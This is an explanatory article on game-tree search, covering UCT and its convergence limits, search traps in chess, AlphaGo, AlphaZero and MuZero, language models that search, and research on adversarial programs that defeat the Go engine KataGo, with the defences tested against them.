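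### When averages mislead

Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move, and nine of them lose while one refutes the move. After one visit to each reply, the move averages 0.9, but its minimax value is 0.

Further visits correct this because the opponent also follows the UCT rule. The refutation has the best record for the opponent, so it receives more and more of the visits. If *C* = 1.414 and each reply always gives the same result, the average changes as follows.

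| Visits to the move | Average for the planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | about 0.10 |
| 10,000 | about 0.015 |

An alternative move with a steady average of 0.5 would look worse for most of the first 90 visits. The correction takes longer if the refutation requires several precise moves, because the search has to find each of them.

With few simulations, averaging playout results is more accurate than copying up the best reply's value, as minimax does. Coulom compared the two methods on 1,500 positions from games on the small board, where scores are in points of territory. With 128 simulations, averaging underestimated a position for the player to move by about 3 points, while taking the maximum overestimated it by 37. When each move has had only a few playouts, the move with the highest average is usually the luckiest one. With 262,144 simulations, the maximum was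 slightly better, at 0.25 points too high against 0.6 too low for the average. Crazy Stone used a blend that moved from the average towards the maximum as simulations accumulated, while UCT uses plain averages.

The price is a long memory. If a position has an average of *a* after *n* visits, and every later simulation is a win, then it takes

$$n\,\frac{\tau-a}{1-\tau}$$

more visits to raise the average to τ, as Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, worked out. A position with an average of 0.2 after 1,000 visits needs 7,000 straight wins to reach 0.9. In a timed game, the program may run out of time before it recovers from a bad start.

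### What is proved about convergence

In a finite game without chance or hidden information, UCT's averages approach the minimax values. The logarithm in the bonus keeps growing, so a move that has been tried rarely eventually gets the highest score, and the program keeps returning to every position. Positions where the game ends give exact results. One ply above them, worse moves take up an ever smaller share of the visits, so the average approaches the value of the best move. The same reasoning applies to each higher ply, up to the starting position.

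This argument doesn't show how long it takes. For problems with a single decision-maker and a limited number of steps, Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that the error after *n* simulations is of the order of log(*n*)/*n*, and that the chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero at a polynomial rate. They also tested UCT on random two-player game trees. With branching factor *B* and depth *D*, it needed about *B*<sup>*D*/2</sup> simulations to find the right move, much like alpha-beta.

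*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) described a gap in the proof. The proof assumed that the probability of the average at a position straying far from its expected value shrinks exponentially. This holds at the bottom of the tree, where results are independent. Higher up, each result depends on choices the program made because of earlier results, but the proof still treated the results as independent. Other researchers had already shown that the assumption of exponential shrinking fails for UCB1 even with ordinary slot machines.

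Shah and colleagues repaired the analysis by changing the bonus. Theirs is proportional to *N*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n*(*a*), which grows much faster with *N* than the logarithmic one. For a move with 10 visits out of a million, the logarithmic formula without its constant gives about 1.2 and the new one gives 10, so the program returns to neglected moves far more often. With this bonus they proved that

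$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n]-V^*\right|\le \gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2}).$$

Here *V*\* is the true value, *V̂<sub>n</sub>* is the estimate after *n* simulations, *H* is the depth of the tree, ε<sub>0</sub> is the largest error in the evaluations at the bottom of the tree, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Halving the second term takes four times as many simulations. The theorem assumes one decision-maker, a fixed depth and moves whose consequences are certain, so it doesn't cover two-player games. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to moves with uncertain consequences in 2025.

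The constants hidden in such formulas can be enormous. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, built a one-player puzzle to show this. At each of *D* steps, the player either stops or continues. With *D* = 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing all twenty times gives 1. Every early sample of continuing gives a lower reward than stopping, so the program keeps stopping. To find the reward of 1, it has to continue at all twenty steps within a single simulation, and at each step the exploration bonus for continuing must outweigh the higher average reward for stopping.

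*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) fixed an oversight in the original proof. In the worst case, UCT needs at least *e* to the power *e*<sup>25</sup> simulations with only 16 steps, a number with about 31 billion digits. Trying every sequence of 16 two-way choices takes 65,536. A polynomial bonus reduces the number UCT needs, but it is still more than 10<sup>100</sup> at 25 steps, and AlphaGo's selection rule has a similar worst case.

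These puzzles are far from typical, and UCT plays real games well. But a chess sacrifice is similar in some ways, since it looks bad until the player finds several correct moves in a row. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the start of the tree. This avoids the extreme failure, but it samples good and bad moves almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, losing much of the selectivity that makes UCT useful.

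### Search traps in chess

Crazy Stone won a six-round tournament of programs on the small Go board in 2006, but it won only 25%, 32% and 36% of its games against the classical program GNU Go with 4, 8 and 16 minutes per game, respectively. According to Coulom, most of its losses came from tactical sequences that were too deep for it but that GNU Go found easily, while it won because it judged the whole board better.

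This weakness matters more in chess than in Go. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied *search traps*, positions that a player enters by a bad move and from which the opponent has a short forced win. In a level-5 trap, for example, the win takes at most five plies, and a minimax search that starts one ply earlier and looks six plies ahead always finds it. They looked for moves into shallow traps at four points in each of 200 grandmaster games. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions had at least one. In games with partly random moves, the figure was up to 15%. Such traps are very unlikely in Go, where the total territory decides the game and a sudden end is rare.

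They then let UCT examine about as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The results below are for four boards, one for each level. The scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a correct estimate for the trap is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's estimate for minimax's best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
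| 5 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could hardly distinguish the best move from one that loses by force. In the next test, UCT started inside the trap with a budget of ten times as many positions as minimax. It quickly identified the level-3 trap as lost, but at levels 5 and 7 its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, though it found the level-7 win in some runs. In the level-5 trap, it used nearly 70% of its simulations on positions more than five plies deep, which provided no useful information.

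Part of the reason is that the search must find an answer to each of the opponent's replies. A single decision-maker can keep following one good line, but in a two-player game the losing side switches to another reply whenever one starts to look bad. If the opponent has two replies at every turn, a win that is *d* plies deep requires answers along 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> lines. In artificial game trees, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the decisive moves.

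Many chess positions are unforgiving in this way. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) used deep Stockfish searches to count how many of the available moves would turn a favourable position into an unfavourable one. In about 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the available moves did this. They also showed that more search can make UCT choose worse moves, a pathology that Nau found in minimax. Their proof needs an extreme exploration constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, but they also observed the effect in experiments on artificial games.

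### Recording proven results

The averages converge slowly partly because plain UCT treats a finished game like any other sample. In the five-counter example, the search reached a game in which the opponent took the last three counters. This proves that taking two loses, but the move's average was still 1/2.

In 2008, Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito proposed a remedy called MCTS-Solver. When a simulation reaches the end of the game within the tree, the program marks that position as a proven win or loss and passes the result up the tree by the minimax rule. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent. The program stops sampling proven positions. In the example with ten replies, if the refutation ends the game, the program proves that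 the move loses after at most ten visits, whereas without the solver the move would still have an average of 0.45 after a hundred.

Lines of Action is a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces, and it can end suddenly. In tests on this game, a program with the solver scored about 65% against the same program without it. The solver also removes the worst case of the stop-or-continue puzzle, because the proof of that worst case assumes that the search keeps revisiting endings it has already seen.

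The solver cannot prove anything about a line that loses a queen with forty moves left to play. Ramanujan and colleagues called positions with such lines *soft traps* and looked for them by comparing a 2-ply and an 8-ply minimax search. The two searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move at least once in 26 of 50 grandmaster games. Better playouts may help. On a typical grandmaster position, playouts in which both players searched 2 plies ranked the moves almost as the 8-ply search did, while random playouts did not. The 2-ply playouts are much slower than random ones, so a program can run fewer of them.

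### When each method does better

Plaat compares minimax and Monte Carlo Tree Search by how they choose which moves to search, back up values, and evaluate positions. A program can combine choices from both methods, and experiments that change one choice at a time help explain which method suits which game.

When neither program has any knowledge of the game, Monte Carlo Tree Search has the advantage over minimax. Ramanujan and colleagues played UCT, a form of Monte Carlo Tree Search, against minimax in chess. Neither program had any chess knowledge, so minimax evaluated positions with one random playout each. When both searched the same number of positions, UCT scored 74% against a 2-ply search, 94% against 4 plies and 96% against 6 plies, with 100 games at each depth.

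The result reverses when both methods have a good evaluation function. Replacing UCT's playouts with the evaluation from the program GNU Chess made UCT much stronger: with 100 simulations, it scored 85.5% against a version that ran 10,000 random playouts. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a 2-ply minimax search with the same evaluation. Since both sides had the same chess knowledge, the difference came from the search. Chess has many positions where one reply decides the game, and UCT's averaging handles these badly.

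In Go, by contrast, the change made programs stronger. By about 2011, the program Zen had reached 4 dan on the server where classical programs had been 6 kyu, a gain of nine ranks. On the small board, Fuego beat the top professional Zhou Junxun in an even game in 2009. On the full board, programs needed a head start to beat professionals until AlphaGo added neural networks, but the head start shrank from six stones in 2010 to four by 2013.

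Part of this progress came from sharing results between positions. In Go, a good move is often still good after a few stones are played elsewhere, so programs also counted simulations in which a player made the move later. Gelly and colleagues give an example of a move that lost its only simulation as the first move but won seven of the nine in which it appeared. The method, called RAVE, combines the two averages and relies more on the direct one as visits accumulate. With RAVE, the program MoGo played best with *C* = 0. The shared results already gave it information about moves it had not selected, so it did not need to explore them deliberately.

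Some games don't clearly favour either method. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that minimax and Monte Carlo Tree Search both play well with little tuning in Mancala, a family of games in which players move seeds around a row of pits. Which method suits which game has also changed since programs began to learn their evaluation functions. Athénan used a form of minimax to win many gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, which includes games where people once struggled to write a good evaluation by hand.

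Playouts remain useful when there is no time to train anything, for example in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it has to play. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (Cazenave, 2025) extends the sharing idea to simulations that contain the same moves in any order. On 11 by 11 boards, with equal thinking time, the new method won 68 to 76% of its Hex games and about 62 to 63% of its Go games against GRAVE, a strong successor to RAVE. On the smallest Hex board it lost slightly more often than it won, because the extra bookkeeping slowed it down. Both methods are kinds of Monte Carlo Tree Search, so these matches do not show how either would do against alpha-beta with equally little preparation.

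## What do trained neural networks add to search?

The Monte Carlo Tree Search described so far has two weaknesses. At a new position it has no information about which moves are good, and it evaluates positions with playouts in which both sides play badly. Neural networks can help with both. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. A *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, so the search can begin with promising moves. A *value network* takes a position and estimates the result, so the search doesn't have to play the game to its end. Plaat recalls that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

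### The PUCT rule

UCT tries every move once before it repeats any, which can take 200 simulations in a single Go position. AlphaGo and its successors use a rule called PUCT, in which the P stands for "predictor". It scores a move *a* as

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

*Q*(*a*), *n*(*a*), *N* and the constant *c* have the same roles as in UCT. *P*(*a*), called the move's *prior*, is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. The bonus is proportional to the prior. It grows with √*N* while the program tries other moves, and shrinks as the program tries this one more often. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the formula also works for untried moves, so the program doesn't have to try every move.

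The three moves from the UCT example show the difference. Their visits and averages are unchanged, the priors are invented, and *c* is 1.25.

| Move | Visits | Average | Prior | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Y | 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Z | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

UCT with *C* = 1.414 chose Z because Z had few visits. PUCT chooses X because the network gives Z a low prior, and the results of ten visits have not shown Z to be better than that prior suggests. With a prior of 0.50, Z would score 0.97 and come first.

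The program can take a very long time to try a good move with a tiny prior. If the move's prior is 0.001, the other moves average 0.6 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and untried moves start at 0, the program visits the position about 230,000 times before it tries the move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a later program, MuZero, that increases *c* as visits accumulate. This reduces the delay to about 55,000 visits, still far more than the 800 simulations per move that MuZero used in board games.

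### AlphaGo

As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. The network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

They then improved the network by *self-play*, which means training a program on games against copies of itself. Each opponent was a randomly chosen earlier version, so that the network would not learn to beat only the latest one. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

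The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.23. One evaluation by the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

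AlphaGo still used playouts. It averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout, and this version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. On a single machine it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, five months before the match with Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the network trained on human games than with priors from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The search needs some variety because it can correct a move's bad prior only by trying that move.

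### Training without human games or playouts

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games, no playouts and no hand-designed description of the position. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that starts with a network that plays at random:

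1. The program plays games against itself. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations, using PUCT and the current network.
2. For every position, it records the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, who won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the visit shares and its value matches the winner.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

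Step 3 makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a .$$

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, *v* is the network's value, π<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of visits that move *a* received, and *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the network's probability for it. The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large.

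Suppose the network gives X, Y and Z the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, but the search finds that Z is strong and spends 65% of its visits on it, with 25% on X and 10% on Y. The second term is then 2.20, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares. If the network estimated the position's value as 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64.

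The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Once the network has learned to pick those moves without searching, the next search starts from better guesses and can look further ahead. The network learns its value estimates from the winners of finished games, which the rules of Go determine.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's neural-network chips, and its opponent on 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day.

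### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. It dropped Go-specific tricks, such as rotating the board to get extra training positions, and skipped the test in step 4, always playing with the latest network. Training for chess took about 9 hours, with some 5,000 chips generating games.

AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in its first match against Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that each side had exactly one minute per move and that Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table. Chess programmers objected that these conditions handicapped Stockfish, which normally controls how long it spends on each move.

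A second match of 1,000 games gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, with Stockfish running on 44 processor cores. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. According to chess24, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but Stockfish won when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program that used alpha-beta search.

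Silver and colleagues took these results as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta is the better search for chess. However, AlphaZero and Stockfish also differed in hardware and evaluation, and Stockfish's evaluation was still handwritten. After Stockfish added a small neural network for evaluation in 2020, alpha-beta was again the strongest method in chess, which suggests that much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its evaluation.

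### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, which moves are legal there, and whether the game is over. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part computes the next list from a list and a move, and a third turns any list into move probabilities and a value. Training only requires the network to predict search choices and results correctly for five moves ahead, so the lists don't have to describe the board.

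MuZero still receives the legal moves in the actual position, and it learns from the real results of games. With 800 simulations per move, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but in Go its learned model matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, even at 10 seconds per move.

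### Chess and Go programs since

DeepMind did not release these programs, so volunteers rebuilt them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, which plays Go, in October 2017. Its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, beat Stockfish in the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish then began a run of titles.

KataGo is the leading free Go program. Its creator, David Wu, reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that it needed 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips to surpass an earlier copy of AlphaZero, which had used thousands of chips for two weeks. Training now takes less computation in chess too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that reached a rating of 3,251 against a set of Stockfish opponents after two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips.

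Self-play also works with minimax. Athénan learns a value function, without a policy network, from games that its own minimax search plays. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave report that it learns faster than AlphaZero with less computation and outperforms it in many games.

### How much strength search adds

The AlphaGo Zero team's tournament included the bare network, which picked its most probable move without looking ahead. The other programs had five seconds per move.

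| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's neural network. Without search, the network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 GPUs. But the network had learned by imitating searches, so its strength also came from search done during training.

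Even a small search makes a trained network much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add about 325 rating points, and 512 add about 1,762, which would put it more than 600 points above the top human player. Between those two settings, each doubling of the simulations adds about 240 points. These estimates come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they apply to games against people only if the rating differences carry over. In the 2026 chess system, the same network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move.

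A program can use computation for training or for search during play, and more of one can make up for less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured this with AlphaZero-style programs for Hex. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, a lead of about 120 Elo points. This matches a simple lottery in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, since a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Search can easily replace training even though training uses much more computation. The paper's explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

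A larger network makes each simulation slower, so designers also choose between better evaluations and more simulations. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found the best network sizes for Connect Four and Pentago. If the same pattern holds in Go and chess, AlphaZero would have been stronger after the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. This extrapolates a long way from two small games, and such a network would search far fewer positions per second.

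Search adds much less if the model of the game is poor. In Atari games, MuZero's scores improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations, and it played well even when it followed its policy network without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that its model of these games was less accurate than its model of Go.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how well a network can play on its own. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in each position, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict those evaluations. It had 270 million parameters and learned from about 15 billion examples. To play, it evaluates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest.

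The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess against people and other programs. It was stronger than AlphaZero's network without search, but weaker than AlphaZero with search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the first network's strength with about 30 times less computation by changing how their own network represents the squares of the board.

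These networks don't search the opponent's replies during the game, but Stockfish searched them when it produced the training examples. The network's estimate of a move therefore already accounts for an opponent who answers well. The estimate is wrong where the network fails to generalise from its training examples, and there is no search to correct the error.

### Language models that search

A language model can both evaluate moves, as the neural network does, and apply the rules of the game. Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024) trained a model on chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. The model wrote positions and moves as text and learned to predict legal moves, the position after a move, and how good each move was.

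They then added search in two ways. In *external* search, an ordinary program ran Monte Carlo Tree Search and used the model to suggest moves, predict the resulting positions and evaluate them, without consulting a game engine. In *internal* search, the model wrote out a tree of moves and replies as text and chose a move. Both methods made the model stronger. In chess it reached grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster.

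*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a method between these two in chess. The model drafts a sequence of future moves and positions, then revises the whole draft several times before choosing a move. The model chose the right move more often than a comparable model that used Monte Carlo Tree Search. Internal search and drafting both depend on the model to predict good replies for the opponent, and unlike a full-width minimax search, neither checks every reply.

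### An opponent like itself

A program trained by self-play uses one network for both sides. Its priors for the opponent's moves are the probabilities it would give those moves if it were playing that side, and the value of a position is the average result when copies of the program play it out. A value of 0 in chess means that two copies would probably draw. A position that any opponent would draw and one that most people would lose can both have this value.

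This assumption is safe if the program plays perfectly, since a perfect copy is the hardest possible opponent. But an imperfect program and its copy make the same mistakes. Suppose in the five-counter game the network gives almost no probability to taking three counters at once, and the search is too short to try it. The first player takes two, leaving three. The copy takes one or two, and the first player takes the rest and wins. Every such game trains the network to rate taking two as a good opening, although it loses to an opponent who takes three.

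During training, AlphaGo Zero guarded against this by replacing a quarter of the weight of the priors with random noise at the position where it was about to move, so that the search sometimes visited unlikely moves. In the example, the copy would soon try taking three and win at once. The safeguard is weaker when a refutation needs several unlikely moves in a row, because the search must happen to try each one and rate it highly before the rest have been played. Researchers later found weaknesses of this kind in KataGo by training other programs to look for them.

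Priors from human games can also miss a move. AlphaGo, whose priors came from such games, was ahead in its fourth game against Lee Sedol until Lee's 78th move, and went on to lose. Aja Huang, one of its developers, explained afterwards that the networks had rated the move as unlikely and did not guide the search to the right continuation.

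## Can a weaker player beat a strong search program?

A weaker player can beat a strong search program if the program makes an error that the player can bring about on purpose. Imagine a Go program that plays perfectly except in one rare pattern, which it always gets wrong. Few games reach the pattern, so the program would beat almost everybody and have a very high Elo rating. A beginner who knew how to create the pattern would still beat it every time. An Elo rating summarises results against the opponents a program happens to meet, while exploitability depends on its results against whichever opponent does best against it.

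The two measures can differ a lot between real programs. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for a two-player card game and found some that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a new opponent that had learned to beat them. Each program faced only one such opponent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Game four against Lee Sedol

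AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match was an early hint of the problem. Lee had lost the first three games and seemed to aim for an all-or-nothing fight, where AlphaGo could not win by collecting small advantages. After his unexpected 78th move, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, but the estimate fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

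Lee was one of the best players in the world, though, and AlphaGo won the fifth game. One loss in five games doesn't show whether anybody could cause such an error at will.

### Training an attacker

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which it calls an *adversarial policy*. The program started with a random network and learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's moves.

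The attacker could see KataGo's move probabilities and evaluation for any position, but not the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. An attacker that starts out playing randomly learns little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent, so the researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. Later they also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

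The first attacker won by a trick at the end of the game. Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that cannot avoid capture. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo passed before capturing them. On average, its network predicted a win by about 135 points when it was about to lose by 86. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but the trick failed once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost every game.

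They trained a second attacker against the patched program, with 14% of the computation that KataGo's own training had used. It turned out to beat the unpatched version too:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. At ten million simulations, it takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The attacker ran only 600 simulations per move and gained nothing from running more, so it did not win by looking further ahead.

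### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A surrounded group can survive if it has enough secure empty space inside or can capture some of the stones around it.

The second attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. Then the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring, and a human player would easily find one. But KataGo plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

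For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. By then KataGo may have been in a lost position for many moves, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Search doesn't easily correct this because it relies on the same network. If the network rates positions with a trapped ring as wins, the search is unlikely to explore ways to save the ring until it reaches positions where the capture is obvious. This resembles the horizon effect in chess programs.

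### Novices and experts against the attacker

The attacker is bad at ordinary Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put all players in a single order.

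People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other people have since used the ring against several other Go programs.

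For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He received two extra stones in each game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this head start meant he began the deciding game with a 99% chance of winning. He avoided fights and protected his lead. Shin needed a two-stone head start in ordinary play, while Pelrine could give his opponent nine stones and still win, though the versions and settings of the two programs probably differed.

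Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that he would certainly have won if he had known about this weakness (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Nobody can check this, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an opponent was setting up the ring. By May 2023, KataGo won 94% of its games against the original attacker, even without search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

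In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
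| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence was KataGo's own, with a larger share of ring positions than before. It also failed against the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The error is strange because KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

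In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In each round it learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 simulations per move, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the final attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations, and its training used about a quarter as much computation as KataGo's. An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds was trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo. It succeeded against moderate search but almost never at 4,096 simulations.

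The third defence replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer, while a transformer lets every point draw on information from every other point directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer by self-play until it was about as strong as the top human players at 32,768 simulations per move. It won two of three games against professionals but lost to an adapted version of the ring attack.

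During the nine rounds, training the attacker took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Once someone has found an attack, teaching KataGo to resist that particular attack takes little computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They also suggest defences that change the program while it is under attack. KataGo's network stays the same after a loss, so a method that wins once tends to win again, as Shannon warned about chess programs in 1950.

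### What causes the error?

One explanation is that self-play produces too few ring positions, because both copies of the program misjudge the ring and neither attacks it. The first defence supports this explanation, since a tiny share of such positions was enough to stop the original attacker.

But the nine rounds provided many examples, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the failure. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had encountered, then lost when a ring had a different size or a different group inside. Human players hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

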